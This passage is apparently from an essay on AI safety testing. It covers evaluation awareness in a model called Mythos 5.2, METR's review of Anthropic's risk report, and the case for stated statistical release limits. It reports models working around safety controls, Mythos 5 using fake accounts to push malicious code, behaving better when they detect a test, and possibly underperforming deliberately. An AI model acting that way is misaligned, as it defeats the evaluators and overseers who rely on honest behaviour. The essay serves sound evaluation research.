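The 96% is close to a real figure. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to Help Net Security (November 2026), Anthropic also found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

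A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in its automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that in 43% of transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

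The difference between 43% and 96% matters a great deal. Even if the model never misbehaves when it acts on a suspicion, its rate otherwise can be at most

measured rate / (1 − r).

This is 1.75 times the measured rate when r = 43% and 25 times when r = 96%. When r = 100%, there is no bound. A developer who knew r could include this factor in the safety test. But the calculation assumes that the scenarios the model didn't recognise as tests are otherwise typical of real use. They may well be less tempting, since elaborate temptations are easier to recognise as tests. Tools that read a model's internal activity may also miss some cases in which it suspects a test.

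cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the size nor the direction of the effect. The direction is less obvious than it seems. In the four break-ins, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and a model that believes this may be more reckless than it would be in real use. For that kind of harm, a test could overstate the risk.

The same uncertainty applies to newer models, which behave better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether its successors behave better because of training or because they notice when they are being tested. More tests of the same kind won't settle this, because the models would do well in either case.

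Records of real use are better evidence than tests that imitate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release, Mythos 5.1, reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a billion uses a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 cases a day. Anthropic can collect such records before a public release, but only by exposing itself to the model first. Its staff also use the model differently from the public, and monitoring can miss what the model hides well.

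### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the argument behind the word "low". It covers the models that Anthropic had in July, before Mythos 5.2. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

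METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. It agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

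Parts of Anthropic's argument could become chance constraints, and other parts could not:

| Claim in the risk report | What g could measure | What a guarantee would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hidden capabilities are unlikely | Success rate on difficult tasks carried out covertly | Assurance that the model is trying its best |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Rate of each known misbehaviour | An estimate of how much harm each case could do |
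| Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Whether the model is misaligned, 1 or 0 | A test that detects it with a known error rate |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm | Share of staged attacks that safeguards miss | Attacks as inventive as a capable model's own |
| The list of threats is sufficient | Nothing | Any way to sample threats that nobody has thought of |

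For the claim about unnoticed misalignment, g is easy to write but ε has no role, because a model either has the property or doesn't. A developer could estimate how often the usual checks miss misalignment by deliberately training misaligned models and counting how many pass. The risk report cites experience with adversarially designed training as one of its grounds. But each deliberately misaligned model is only one observation, so even if the checks caught all of ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. To support δ = 5%, the checks would have to catch all of 59 such models, and the models would have to resemble the misaligned ones that ordinary training might produce by accident.

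METR relied mainly on limited capability, which is among the easiest grounds to test. The developer could choose tasks that a model would have to complete in order to cause a catastrophe, and require a success rate below ε. The main weakness of this test is that a model might deliberately do badly. The result also applies only to the model tested, and capabilities grow quickly, so each new release weakens this ground. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, though it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

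### No law or framework sets the number

No major developer's safety framework appears to state a maximum probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's policy defines its thresholds by what a model can do. For example, a model reaches the first threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could replace rare experts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also defined their thresholds by capability. Anthropic rates overall risk in words, and changed its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents, but there is no way to tell how large a change in probability this was.

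The law doesn't set a maximum probability either. Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Californian act sets numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material". The European code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers and decide what is acceptable, but it doesn't set a common maximum probability.

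Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours, but they don't ask manufacturers to demonstrate such a rate for software by testing. Manufacturers must instead follow development rules that become stricter as the possible harm grows.

### The case for writing limits down anyway

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's judgements about risk categories "a function of vibes", though he thinks they are usually right and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low. In one biology exercise, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded the model was below its higher threshold. Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have put the model above it.

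A behavioural limit would answer that question before the test. Once a developer has committed to "at most 5% of these scenarios, with δ = 5%", outsiders can check whether a model passed, and they will notice if the limit rises to 7% for the next release. They can also argue that 5% is too high, whereas a word like "low" is difficult to dispute.

The obligation to decline is also useful because a company that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to interpret a weak or ambiguous result favourably, and an ordinary release decision leaves room to do so. Under a chance constraint, such a result means No Solution Found, and the developer keeps offering the previous model. The developer would also have to count every failed candidate against δ.

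This would work best for harms common enough to count, such as leaking private data, acting without permission, and giving dangerous medical advice. An independent evaluator could hold the test scenarios, run them and publish the number of failures without access to the model's weights. Even then, the evaluator would have to check how often the model recognises the scenarios, and publish that figure beside δ.

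### Why a stated δ could mislead about catastrophes

At δ = 5%, twenty frontier releases could include one model that breaks the limit. That may be tolerable for unauthorised file access, but not for irreversible harm. The developer could lower δ from 5% to one in a million by making a test with no failures only 4.6 times as long. A contract could then state a failure probability of one in a million, and that statement would follow from the theorem.

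It would still say very little about the real risk, because the theorem's assumptions might be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about all arguments for very small probabilities, including those about physics experiments. In the notation used here,

Pr(a violating model is returned) ≤ δ + Pr(an assumption is false).

If there is a 1% chance that the model recognises the tests and hides its behaviour, the bound cannot fall below about 1%, however small δ is. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% is useful, but lowering it further mostly makes the document look more precise.

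The developer could also estimate the second term and publish it alongside δ. This would be more honest than publishing δ alone, and it would show where the risk comes from. But the estimate would be a judgement, much like Anthropic's "low" with a number attached, and more testing in the same scenarios would not improve it.

A failure rate per use is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so failures are not independent, and an event that triggers a harmful behaviour in one copy can trigger it in many at once. A model that is used a billion times a day and fails on average once in a billion uses might cause one isolated failure a day, or none for three years and then a thousand in one afternoon. The average rate, ε and δ are the same in both cases, but safeguards that can contain a single failure might not contain a thousand at once.
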